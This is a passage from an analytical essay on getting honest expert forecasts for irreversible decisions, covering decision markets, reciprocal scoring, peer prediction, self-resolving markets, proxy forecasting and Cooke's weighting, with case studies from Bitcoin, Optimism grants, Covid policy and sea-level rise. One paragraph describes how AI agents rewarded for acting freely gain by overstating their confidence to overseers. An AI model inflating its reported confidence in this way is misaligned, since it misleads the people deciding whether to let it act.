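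For an irreversible act, the worse difficulty is that the decision-maker must sometimes carry out the unwanted option. A government that used such a market to decide whether to release particles into the stratosphere would have to accept a 1 in 100 chance of releasing them, even if every trader expected a disaster. If the disaster would cause a loss of 60 units, the rule's average loss is 0.6 units. An organisation that makes hundreds of small decisions can absorb that average loss, but a government making one decision will lose either nothing or the full 60.

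Traders would also doubt that the government would accept an unlucky draw, since it would have good reason to draw again. If traders expect a redraw, they expect no payment for what they know about the unpopular option, and the incentive to lie returns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem even for hiring, where a manager's promise to occasionally hire the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior".

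In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less demanding scheme that randomises in one direction only. A futarchy would reject at random about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, but would never adopt a change it would have rejected. This suits irreversible acts better, since holding back usually leaves the option open. Hanson expects it to produce good forecasts of what happens without a change, but the forecasts of what happens with one could still be biased.

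Even the first benefit is doubtful. A reader asked under his post whether the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random, and the arithmetic supports that concern. If traders favour half of all proposals, then out of 100 proposals, 50 are rejected on their merits and 2.5 by chance. Random rejections are therefore less than 5 per cent of the total, too few to correct a price that covers all rejections.

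### What an adviser can still report honestly

Othman and Sandholm also showed that a decision maker can give a single expert an incentive to answer honestly if he asks only which option she thinks is best. One simple way is to pay her a small fixed share of whatever the chosen option yields, so that she, like the decision maker, gains most from the best option.

Oesterheld and Conitzer found in 2020 that when an expert's reports drive the decision, she has an incentive to be truthful only about the expected value of the option she recommends, as summarised in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026). The manager can therefore learn that A is the better developer and has a 75 per cent chance of finishing on time, but no payment will reliably elicit the expert's 70 per cent estimate for B. That missing estimate matters a great deal when the decision is irreversible.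 A committee that hears only which option to choose and its expected value can't tell whether the margin over the alternative is wide enough to survive a mistake in the forecast, or so narrow that another test would be worthwhile.

These schemes all assume that experts care only about their pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops that assumption. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the weekend to decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore her incentive to be honest by compensating her for what she would lose by an honest forecast, for instance by paying her that amount whenever the ceremony goes to the park. But he has to know how much holding the ceremony in the hall is worth to her. If he knows this only roughly, Boutilier can limit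 how far she will distort the forecast but cannot generally guarantee that it will be honest.

Lovén and colleagues calculate a similar distortion for AI agents that must report their confidence before they get permission to act. If training rewards an agent both for accuracy, measured by the Brier score, and for acting freely, the agent does best by overstating its confidence. The overstatement scales as a/(2c), where a is the weight on acting freely and c is the weight on accuracy. When a is a fifth of c, the overstatement is about 0.10, so an agent with a 70 per cent chance of success would report roughly 80 per cent. Human experts can have the same incentive, because the people who know a protocol or model best often built it and want it launched.

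### Bitcoin's split that never happened

In 2017 a group of companies planned to change Bitcoin's rules so that each block of transactions could hold two megabytes instead of one. Many developers opposed the plan, called SegWit2x. If some of the network adopted the new rules and the rest kept the old ones, Bitcoin would split into two currencies.

On 5 October the exchange Bitfinex introduced a pair of tokens for betting on the split, according to its *Chain Split Tokens*. CryptoCoinsNews reported that customers could exchange one bitcoin for one BT1 and one BT2, and could exchange the pair back at any time. After a split, the exchange would convert BT1 into the coin that followed the old rules and BT2 into the new coin, according to BitMEX Research's *The Bitfinex chain split tokens*.

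BT2 once traded at $1,253, but support for the plan was already weakening. Morris (2017) reported in mid-October that F2Pool, a large group of miners (the operators who add blocks to the ledger), had withdrawn. On 8 November the project's leaders called it off for lack of consensus. Roberts (2017), in *Bitcoin Price Goes Bananas as Currency Avoids Split*, described how bitcoin rose nearly 10 per cent in a day to about $7,700 and BT2 collapsed. Some traders hoped that the split would go ahead anyway, and BT2 still fetched $225 on 17 November, according to Fortune (2017), but the split never happened. The tokens were due to expire on 31 December, and Coin Bureau reported that holders of BT2 would get nothing.

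CoinDesk's *A Crypto Crystal Ball* concluded that futures prices had, in a way, pointed to this result. It also found that the prices of similar tokens had given a good forecast before an earlier split. Tokens for Bitcoin Cash had traded at 10 to 20 per cent of the price of a bitcoin, and the real coin was later worth about 14 per cent.

Unlike in Hanson's design, holders of the SegWit2x token BT2 got no refund when the split failed to happen. The token's price therefore combined the chance of a split with the value of the new coin. A price of $1,253 could mean a certain split and a coin worth $1,253, or a 25 per cent chance of a coin worth about $5,000. A refund would have separated the coin's value from the chance of a split. Even then, traders would have been estimating what each coin would be worth if both existed, not whether Bitcoin as a whole would do better with larger blocks.

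People in the project also disagreed about what the price meant. In a mailing-list thread, *F2Pool backing out of NYA* (2017), the cryptographer Adam Back took the low price as a sign that less than 40 per cent of the mining power would follow the new rules. Another participant called the futures market "rigged" and expected miners to ignore it. The leaders said they stopped because of a lack of consensus, so it isn't clear that the price influenced them.

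### Optimism's grants

Optimism, a network of blockchains built on top of Ethereum, ran something closer to Hanson's design in 2025. Forecasters and an existing committee, the Grants Council, each picked five projects from the same list of 22. Every project picked would receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The grants were meant to raise the value of the assets that users deposit with these projects on Optimism's chains, and the forecasters bet on how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days. Optimism had announced beforehand that forecasters would not bet real money.

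According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters predicted gains of $59 million, $48 million, $47 million, $44 million and $41.2 million for the five winning projects, about $239 million in all. A commenter on the findings put the actual gain at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the top project, gained nothing, apparently because of confusion about which deposits counted.

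The market did better at ranking projects. The forecasters' five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's. They included the two best performers on the whole list, but also the worst project that either group picked. Most of the advantage came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The groups shared two picks, so the comparison rests on three projects on each side. Council members objected that they had received little more than a list of names, and that a random draw would have been a fairer comparison. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual process.

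Optimism suggests several reasons for the inflated forecasts. Nobody lost real money by exaggerating, projects could gain by talking up their own prospects, and some forecasters may have bet to influence the grants. The market also opened with 50 million play tokens of liquidity, which may have anchored the forecasts. The forecasts were too imprecise for choosing which projects to fund. The fifth project, which received a grant, and the sixth, which did not, both had predicted gains of $41.2 million, while the average error on the five winners was about $42 million. Errors that inflate every forecast equally do little harm to a ranking, but they can do a great deal when someone has to decide whether an irreversible act is worth doing at all.

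The forecasters also predicted how much a project would grow, not how much of that growth the grant would cause, so a project that was about to grow anyway would look like a good investment. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tried to isolate the grants' effect by comparing the five funded projects with the 17 others, and found mixed evidence.

The Bitcoin tokens and the grants market each ran for about three months or less. When the outcome is decades away, the interest traders could earn elsewhere can be enough to keep them out. At 4 per cent a year, the savings rate the Manifold newsletter uses, 50 cents left in a bank for thirty years grows to about $1.62. A trader would do better to save the 50 cents than to spend it on a contract that returns at most $1 after the same period, even if sure of winning. Organisers could pay interest on the stakes, but traders would have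 to trust them to still be there to pay it.

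## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Organisers can pay forecasters sooner, or without ever learning the outcome, by scoring them against each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose one way to do this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate teams, and pay each member according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

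Since nobody has to observe the outcome, organisers can ask about options that no one will choose. They can also word the questions to avoid decision selection bias. For example, governments are more likely to impose a mask mandate when a pandemic is severe, which would otherwise distort forecasts about the mandate. Karger and colleagues therefore ask for the expected deaths as things stand, and then for the number if the government imposed the mandate immediately and nothing else changed. The difference is the estimated effect of the mandate. A second team can answer both questions within days.

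### Why matching others might produce honest forecasts

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick web search, or arrive at 500 million after careful modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. If they all write 0, none of them gains by working harder, because they would lose the prize if only one of them answered 500 million. Likewise, if they all write 100 million or all write 500 million, none of them gains by changing their answer alone.

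Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the careful work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, which is hard to accept for an unprecedented decision, where careful people often disagree. The argument is also weaker for teams than for three people. Anna can deny the others the prize by herself, but one conscientious member of a team of twelve hardly moves its median, so forecasters must expect careful work from most of the other team. The newsletter post *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that forecasters who expect weak answers do best to give weak answers too. This is why Karger and colleagues rely on superforecasters, people who have performed in the top 2 per cent over several forecasting tournaments.

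They also model forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize. A forecaster who reports f, when the truth is θ and the average report is f̄, receives

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where α is how much she cares about being right, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best report is an average of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of what others will say, weighted by α and π. In the model these two estimates are the same, because each forecaster has one unbiased piece of evidence and no earlier opinion. She therefore reports what she believes, and a larger prize makes her work harder. Real experts do have earlier opinions, many of them shared. A forecaster who expects others to stay close to the accepted view has a reason to move her own report towards it.

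This is a serious problem when one person knows something alarming. Suppose two teams estimate the chance that an upgrade has a serious fault, and everyone starts at 10 per cent. One forecaster then finds a flaw that raises her own estimate to 60 per cent. If she sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other team will find it too, and the prize falls with the squared distance from their median, her best report is

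0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 per cent

Karger and colleagues' remedy is large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw, all 50 will miss it only 0.5 per cent of the time, so the forecaster does best to report almost her full 60 per cent. But if each has a 1 per cent chance, all 50 will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and her best report is only about 30 per cent. Large teams therefore help with information many people could find, such as an untranslated article, but much less with a flaw that only the programmer who wrote the code is likely to notice.

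### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could soon check. They asked 1,479 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases in New York, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. After they excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, 1,284 participants remained in three randomly assigned groups. In the Brier group, the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group had a lottery for the same prizes.

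| Group | Error of best estimate | Error over full distribution | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are group medians, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. On best estimates, the reciprocal and Brier groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both were more accurate than the control group.

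Participants also gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th. The reciprocal group's percentiles scored slightly worse than the Brier group's (p = 0.03). This result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome. A forecaster minimises that sum, on average, by giving the same number five times, so the measure penalises forecasters who report their uncertainty honestly. The reciprocal group may have done worse partly because its members gave wider ranges.

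Lehmann (2024), reviewing the experiment in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, finds the results promising but notes that the two teams were not matched. Ordinary participants were trying to match the forecasts of a far more skilled panel, which they could reasonably treat as a stand-in for the truth. The instructions also told them that being accurate was the best way to win, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the advice.

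### Agreement on Covid policies

Karger and colleagues used two matched teams in August 2020, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Although the teams had no contact, their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent no deaths in 2020.

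The forecasters' median estimate for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths. The United States reported almost 379,000. The shortfall of 99,000 was about twice the effect they expected from the strongest bundle. They did worse on 2021, with a median estimate of about 110,000 deaths and a 95th percentile of 300,000. By 29 September the country had already reported nearly 317,000. Two teams can agree closely because they have read the same epidemiological models, and they will then share the models' errors.

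The ranking of policies could still be right, because an error that affects every forecast equally disappears when one forecast is subtracted from another. Later research supports parts of the ranking. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a similar ban second from last. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most that American governments adopted. *Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests that even a perfect match with the research would not have been very impressive, because forecasters could have found the best paper and copied its results.

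Seven of the 19 forecasters who later completed an anonymous survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. On average, they put the difference at 15 per cent. The most common reason was that they took their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three forecasters said they might have had information the other team lacked, which is the most worrying reason when a decision is irreversible.

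Agreement among forecasters carries some information about accuracy. Lehmann describes a study by Wang and colleagues that used five peer-based scores to rank forecasters from past tournaments. Keeping only the top tenth of forecasters slightly improved the combined forecast in many of the datasets. But those forecasters expected organisers to score them against real outcomes, so the study doesn't show how people behave when organisers reward only agreement.

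### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring is one of a family of methods for paying people to report honestly when nobody can check the answer. The simplest is to pay two people if they give the same answer. But if both see a photograph of an Iberian lynx, an expert who recognises the species is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

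Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. In Lehmann's example, referees know that 20 per cent of the papers submitted to a journal are good. A referee who likes a paper should think it more than 20 per cent likely that another referee will like it too. The editor turns her verdict into a probability that the other referee will approve, and uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the other referee's verdict. The first referee then does best by giving her honest verdict, if the other referee is honest too. However, the editor has to know what the referees believed beforehand, and the referees can earn at least as much by agreeing to reject everything. Safety reviewers could likewise agree to approve everything.

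Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the organiser to know those earlier beliefs. It asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and it rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 per cent of a panel judge a model unsafe to release, when members had predicted 15 per cent on average. An answer of "unsafe" scores ln(0.30/0.15) ≈ 0.69, and "safe" scores ln(0.70/0.85) ≈ −0.19. The minority answer scores higher, which could not happen under a rule that rewards only agreement. People have a reason to be honest because they treat their own judgment as evidence of what others think, so someone who finds the model unsafe will expect that view to be more common than her colleagues predict. The argument requires a large panel whose members started with the same beliefs and update them in the same way.

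After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms that score people's reports against each other, Lehmann calls the evidence that they improve accuracy "sparse and generally weak" and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers paid a fixed fee were more honest. The conditions were unfavorable to peer prediction, because repetition made coordination easy and telling the truth took no effort.

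In most tests of the truth serum, experimenters tell people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" because it works only as long as people believe the claim. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to give real money gave 44 per cent of their earnings. Those asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77 per cent, but only 47 per cent if the experimenters had also told them that honesty would earn them the most. In a study by Barrage and Lee, a similar message affected only women and inexperienced participants, so it may do little for a panel of senior engineers.

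When Zhou and colleagues used the truth serum to score experts' long-term energy forecasts, the scores made little sense. Experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11 to 25 per cent, or by at least 51 per cent, would have received high scores, while those who chose the range in between would have received negative scores.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score each forecaster against somebody who has seen more evidence. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If a participant moved the forecast from p to q, and the last forecast is r, she receives

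r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster moves the estimated chance of a serious fault from 10 to 25 per cent. If the last forecast is 30 per cent, she scores 0.147. If it is back at 10 per cent, she scores −0.072. If everyone repeats the same number to avoid the work, they all score zero, so honest work scores higher.

A forecaster who is scored against the last forecast can do best by being honest, because the last participant will know what she knows and more. If she now thinks the chance of a fault is 25 per cent, she can't predict whether further honest evidence will raise or lower it, so her best guess of the last forecast is also 25 per cent.

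She could still gain by misleading the people who follow her. To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues pay a flat fee to the last k participants and score only the earlier ones, so at least k people with new evidence follow each scored forecast. They derive a limit on how far a false report could shift the final forecast she expects. If each person's evidence points the right way two times in three, this limit falls below one percentage point only when k is at least 62. If the evidence is right nine times in ten, 11 people are enough, but many technical questions don't have 11 people with independent evidence.

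One objection is that the last participant has too much power. In a simpler market that paid out at its own closing price, a manipulator could push the price wherever she liked, since no later outcome would determine whether she or the traders who pushed it back made money.

Srinivasan and colleagues guard against manipulation by closing the market at random. To get an average of 100 scored forecasts with k at 62, the organiser would close the market with probability 1/162 after each report. No participant would know she was last until it was too late to exploit it, and each would have about a 68 per cent chance of being scored. If a tenth of the participants were manipulators, a manipulator would give the last forecast about a tenth of the time. That may be tolerable over hundreds of questions, but it is a lot for a single irreversible decision. The organiser can reduce the danger by averaging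 several late forecasts or by reserving the last k places for people she trusts.

Random closing does not help if participants disagree about fundamentals. The proof assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) imagine two groups with different priors. If the last forecaster comes from one group and ignores the other's reports, everyone in the other group is scored on assumptions they reject. Brown and McCormick conclude that people would not generally report honestly in such a market. Experts on solar geoengineering or advanced AI often disagree in this way. Brown and McCormick also warn that if traders have no verified identities, the organiser can exclude only the last k trades, and one person could make many of them. Blockchain projects would have to solve this problem before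 using such a market to judge an upgrade.

The proof also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the truth. Sixty engineers who have read the same audit don't provide sixty independent pieces of evidence. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market on the evidence traders contribute rather than on their beliefs. Outsiders could then inspect that evidence, and traders with nothing new to contribute could still bet.

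Lehmann reviews two experiments with earlier kinds of self-resolving market. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that one was as accurate as an ordinary market at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have understood how the two markets differed. Slamka and colleagues (2012) tested three designs on 78 people. All three did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions. Srinivasan and colleagues consider empirical tests of their design the most important next step.

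### Forecasting a test result instead

Decision makers can avoid depending on other people's opinions if they can find a fact that will become known whatever they decide. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest that a decision maker with her own independent evidence about the options ask experts to forecast that evidence, called the proxy. She scores their forecasts against the proxy, then chooses the option that looks best. The experts' payment doesn't depend on her choice, so they can't gain by influencing it, and she never has to pick an option at random.

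Take a committee that must decide whether to activate a network upgrade. It commissions a confidential audit and asks experts to forecast whether the audit will raise an alarm. Suppose the audit raises one with probability 2/3 if the upgrade has a serious fault and 1/3 if it doesn't. These are also the probabilities that Wang and Pfeiffer use in their simulations. An expert who puts the chance of a fault at q should then forecast an alarm with probability

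a = 1/3 + q/3

An expert who believes that q is 40 per cent reports a figure, a, of about 47 per cent, and the committee recovers her belief by calculating 3a − 1. The committee scores her as soon as the audit ends, before the commitment point.

The committee then combines the experts' estimate with the audit's result. A clean audit lowers the chance of a fault from 40 to 25 per cent, and an alarm raises it to 57 per cent. If a sound upgrade gains 10 and a faulty one loses 60, as in the earlier example, the committee should go ahead only if the chance of a fault is below one in seven. It should therefore refuse even after a clean audit. If the experts had put the chance of a fault at 10 per cent, a clean audit would have lowered it to about 5 per cent, and the committee should have gone ahead.

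If there are two versions of the upgrade, the committee can audit both, or collect forecasts on both and pick one at random to audit. Auditing the worse version would be a much smaller mistake than adopting it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could likewise ask experts to forecast the result of a misuse test that an outside team will run whether or not the weights are released.

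A decision maker without evidence of her own can give one adviser a share of the profits in exchange for his evidence, then have the other experts forecast what he reports. But the adviser must wait for the outcome. As an alternative, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest using peer prediction to obtain evidence from two people and using one of their reports as the proxy. This avoids the wait but brings back the risk of collusion. They tested only the version in which the decision maker has her own evidence, using simulations with learning programs. The programs performed about as well as a statistical model that had all the information.

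A weak proxy gives experts little reason to be honest. Suppose an expert believes the chance of a fault is 40 per cent but reports 10 per cent, and this changes her forecast of an alarm by only 10 percentage points. The lie adds 0.01 to her expected Brier score, compared with 0.09 if the committee could score her on the fault itself. With an audit that catches 80 per cent of serious faults and raises false alarms 10 per cent of the time, it would add 0.044. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between the detection probability and the false-alarm rate, so a test that raises alarms equally often with or without a fault gives experts no reason to reveal what they know.

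The method can also turn a warning into reassurance. Suppose an expert is 40 per cent sure the upgrade has a fault, but knows the audit would miss that kind of fault. She honestly forecasts an alarm with probability 1/3, and the committee's formula converts this into a zero chance of a fault. The committee should therefore also ask the experts which serious faults the audit would miss, although it has no way to score their answers.

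## Weighting and pooling experts by their record on other questions

A committee that cannot score experts on the question it faces can score them on similar questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who did well. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method does not reward agreement. But it works only if skill on those questions carries over to the one the committee faces.

### Cooke's classical model

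The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the standard version, now called the classical model, in 1988. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works. Experts estimate the quantities that the decision depends on, and they also answer seed questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert usually gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

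These values create four bins, which should catch the true answers with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers find the share sᵢ of the N seed answers that fell into each bin, and measure how far these shares are from the ideal:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

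C = P(χ²₃ > 2N × I(s, p))

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

Suppose Ines and Tom each answer ten seed questions. Two of the true answers fall outside Ines's 90 per cent ranges, one above and one below, and the other eight split evenly around her medians, so she scores 0.83. Four fall outside Tom's ranges, two above and two below, and he scores 0.10.

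Experts can avoid surprises by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, extend it by 10 per cent at both ends, and usually treat every value inside it as equally likely. If an expert's bin i covers a share rᵢ of this interval, her information on that question is

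Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

and her information score is the average over the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, percentiles of 5, 50 and 95 score zero, because they add nothing to the assumption that all values are equally likely. If Ines typically gives 25, 50 and 75, she scores 0.37. If Tom typically gives 40, 50 and 60, he scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. Ines's product is 0.30 and Tom's is 0.12, so she gets about 72 per cent of the weight and he gets 28. The organisers then average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. If Ines sees a 20 per cent chance that an upgrade will drive out a tenth of small operators, and Tom sees a 2 per cent chance, the pooled figure is 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent under equal weights.

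Calibration matters much more than information in this product. If three answers had fallen above Tom's ranges and three below, his calibration score would have been 0.002, and a cut-off of 0.01 would have left him with no weight. More seed questions also make the test stricter. If Tom had missed 8 out of 20 in the same pattern, instead of 4 out of 10, he would have scored 0.006.

With a cut-off, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by reporting their true percentiles. This guarantee depends on a large number of seed questions, and most panels answer about ten. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes two older criticisms, that the calibration score on its own isn't proper and that changing the seed questions can change the weights considerably. It adds that the calibration test treats seed questions as independent,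 although their answers may share a cause. Suppose all ten questions concern one unusually warm summer, which pushes nine answers into the upper half of a good expert's ranges and one above them. She scores 0.003 and loses her weight, although she misjudged only that summer's weather.

### Whether the weights improve forecasts

Colson and Cooke gathered 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used both to set and to test the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes earlier comparisons of this kind for reusing the seed questions and for judging the pooled forecasts by the same product of scores that determined the weights.

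To avoid reusing questions, Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Their average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.36 to 1.44.

They still judged the forecasts by the product of calibration and information, which hides the trade-off between the two. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75 per cent as high. That trade-off may be good for someone planning a budget, but it is worse for someone facing an irreversible loss, because overly narrow ranges can leave out the disaster.

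Other researchers found smaller benefits. Colson and Cooke recount that Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads and another gives it 20. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is 50 per cent. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the weighted average gives the missing tail only a 32 per cent chance. Cooke is right about the test, but his example also shows how much a single seed question can change the weights.

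The case is stronger for using seed questions to find out whether a panel contains any reliable experts. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Performance weights also helped more in panels whose best expert was well calibrated. If nobody on a panel is statistically accurate on the seed questions, a committee learns that it should be wary of the whole panel, which it would not have learned from equal weighting.

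### Discussion before pooling

Organisers can also try to improve the answers before combining them. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to dominate, but experts may still move towards the majority without learning anything.

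The IDEA protocol is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research a question and answer it privately, then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence and the wording. They answer privately again, and the facilitator averages these second answers. Nobody has to agree, so a lone expert with a serious worry can keep her estimate. Organisers can add seed questions to either procedure.

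### Two ways to average

Suppose that after discussion one engineer puts the chance of a serious fault in an upgrade at 1 per cent and another puts it at 30. The plain average is 15.5 per cent. A facilitator could instead convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), average those, and convert back:

(−4.60 − 0.85)/2 = −2.72, or 6.2 per cent

The committee in the earlier audit example should go ahead only if the chance of a fault is below one in seven, or 14.3 per cent. It would therefore reject the upgrade if it averaged probabilities and accept it if it averaged log-odds.

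The better method depends on why the engineers disagree. If one of them has misunderstood the system and the committee can't tell which, the plain average is correct, because the true figure is equally likely to be 1 or 30 per cent. But if both started at 10 per cent and then saw independent evidence, combining all of it by Bayes's rule gives 3.75 per cent, which is closer to the log-odds average than to the plain average.

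Averaging log-odds also gives extreme confidence more influence. If the first engineer lowers her estimate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the plain average falls only to 15.0 per cent, but the log-odds average falls from 6.2 per cent to about 0.65 per cent. One overconfident expert can thus cancel a colleague's warning. For an irreversible decision, the plain average is the safer default unless the committee has good evidence that very low estimates should be taken literally.

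When experts give ranges, facilitators sometimes average the percentiles. If one expert expects a value between 0 and 10 and another expects one between 90 and 100, the average is a range of 45 to 55, which both consider almost impossible. Colson and Cooke recommend averaging the distributions instead, which keeps both possibilities. In 18 of their 33 studies, forecasts made by averaging percentiles failed a calibration test at the 5 per cent level.

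A facilitator cannot use a formula to determine how much of the experts' evidence is shared. Suppose five engineers each put the chance of a fault at 10 per cent, then lower it to 5 per cent after reading an audit. The combined chance is about 0.26 per cent if they read five independent audits, but still 5 per cent if they all read the same one.

For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula. If the errors of n equally good experts have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

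n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts are worth 1.9 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than 2. Experts who use the same models, as the Covid forecasters probably did, can easily have errors this strongly correlated. Weighting by past performance may make this worse, because it can favour the experts who rely on whichever model has recently done best. A committee may gain more from one competent person with a different model than from ten more who share the usual one.

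### Sea level in 2100

A coastal city deciding how high to build a flood barrier cannot wait to see how fast the ice sheets melt. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used the classical model to estimate that rate. In 2018 they held workshops in Washington and near London, with 22 experts in all. The experts gave percentiles for snowfall, meltwater and ice loss into the sea from Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, for dates up to 2300. They also answered 16 seed questions. One, taken from an earlier exercise, was about the average gain or loss of ice on Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009–10.

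The experts discussed the questions as a group and answered them privately. The next day they saw the provisional results and could revise their answers, though few did. Bamber and colleagues left out the estimates of two experts who had misunderstood a definition or a baseline. Misunderstandings like these can make panel members disagree simply because they are answering different questions.

The experts' calibration scores differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, while their information scores differed by no more than a factor of three. The cut-off that maximised the pool's score on the seed questions would have kept only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose a lower cut-off, 0.01, which kept eight, ensured that both workshops were represented, and gave the pool a score nearly as high as the maximum.

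| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

The choice of weights can matter as much as the climate scenario. In a trial that Bamber and colleagues describe in their briefing note, estimates from an earlier panel of nine experts were pooled to project sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2100 under 3 °C of warming. The average rise was 61.5 cm with equal weights and 33.5 cm with performance weights, which left only two experts in the pool. Cities will have built their barriers long before anyone knows which figure was closer.

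Bamber and colleagues also asked how the processes were linked, such as how likely extreme melting would be if ice loss into the sea were already extreme. Accounting for these links raised the estimates by about 15 per cent. Ignoring them would have been much like treating the five engineers' audits as independent.

The experts' uncertainty grew between the 2012 and 2018 exercises, probably because researchers had learned about new ways for ice to collapse. This is a problem for a city that postpones its barrier until the range narrows. The extra research may still have been valuable if it leads the city to build higher.

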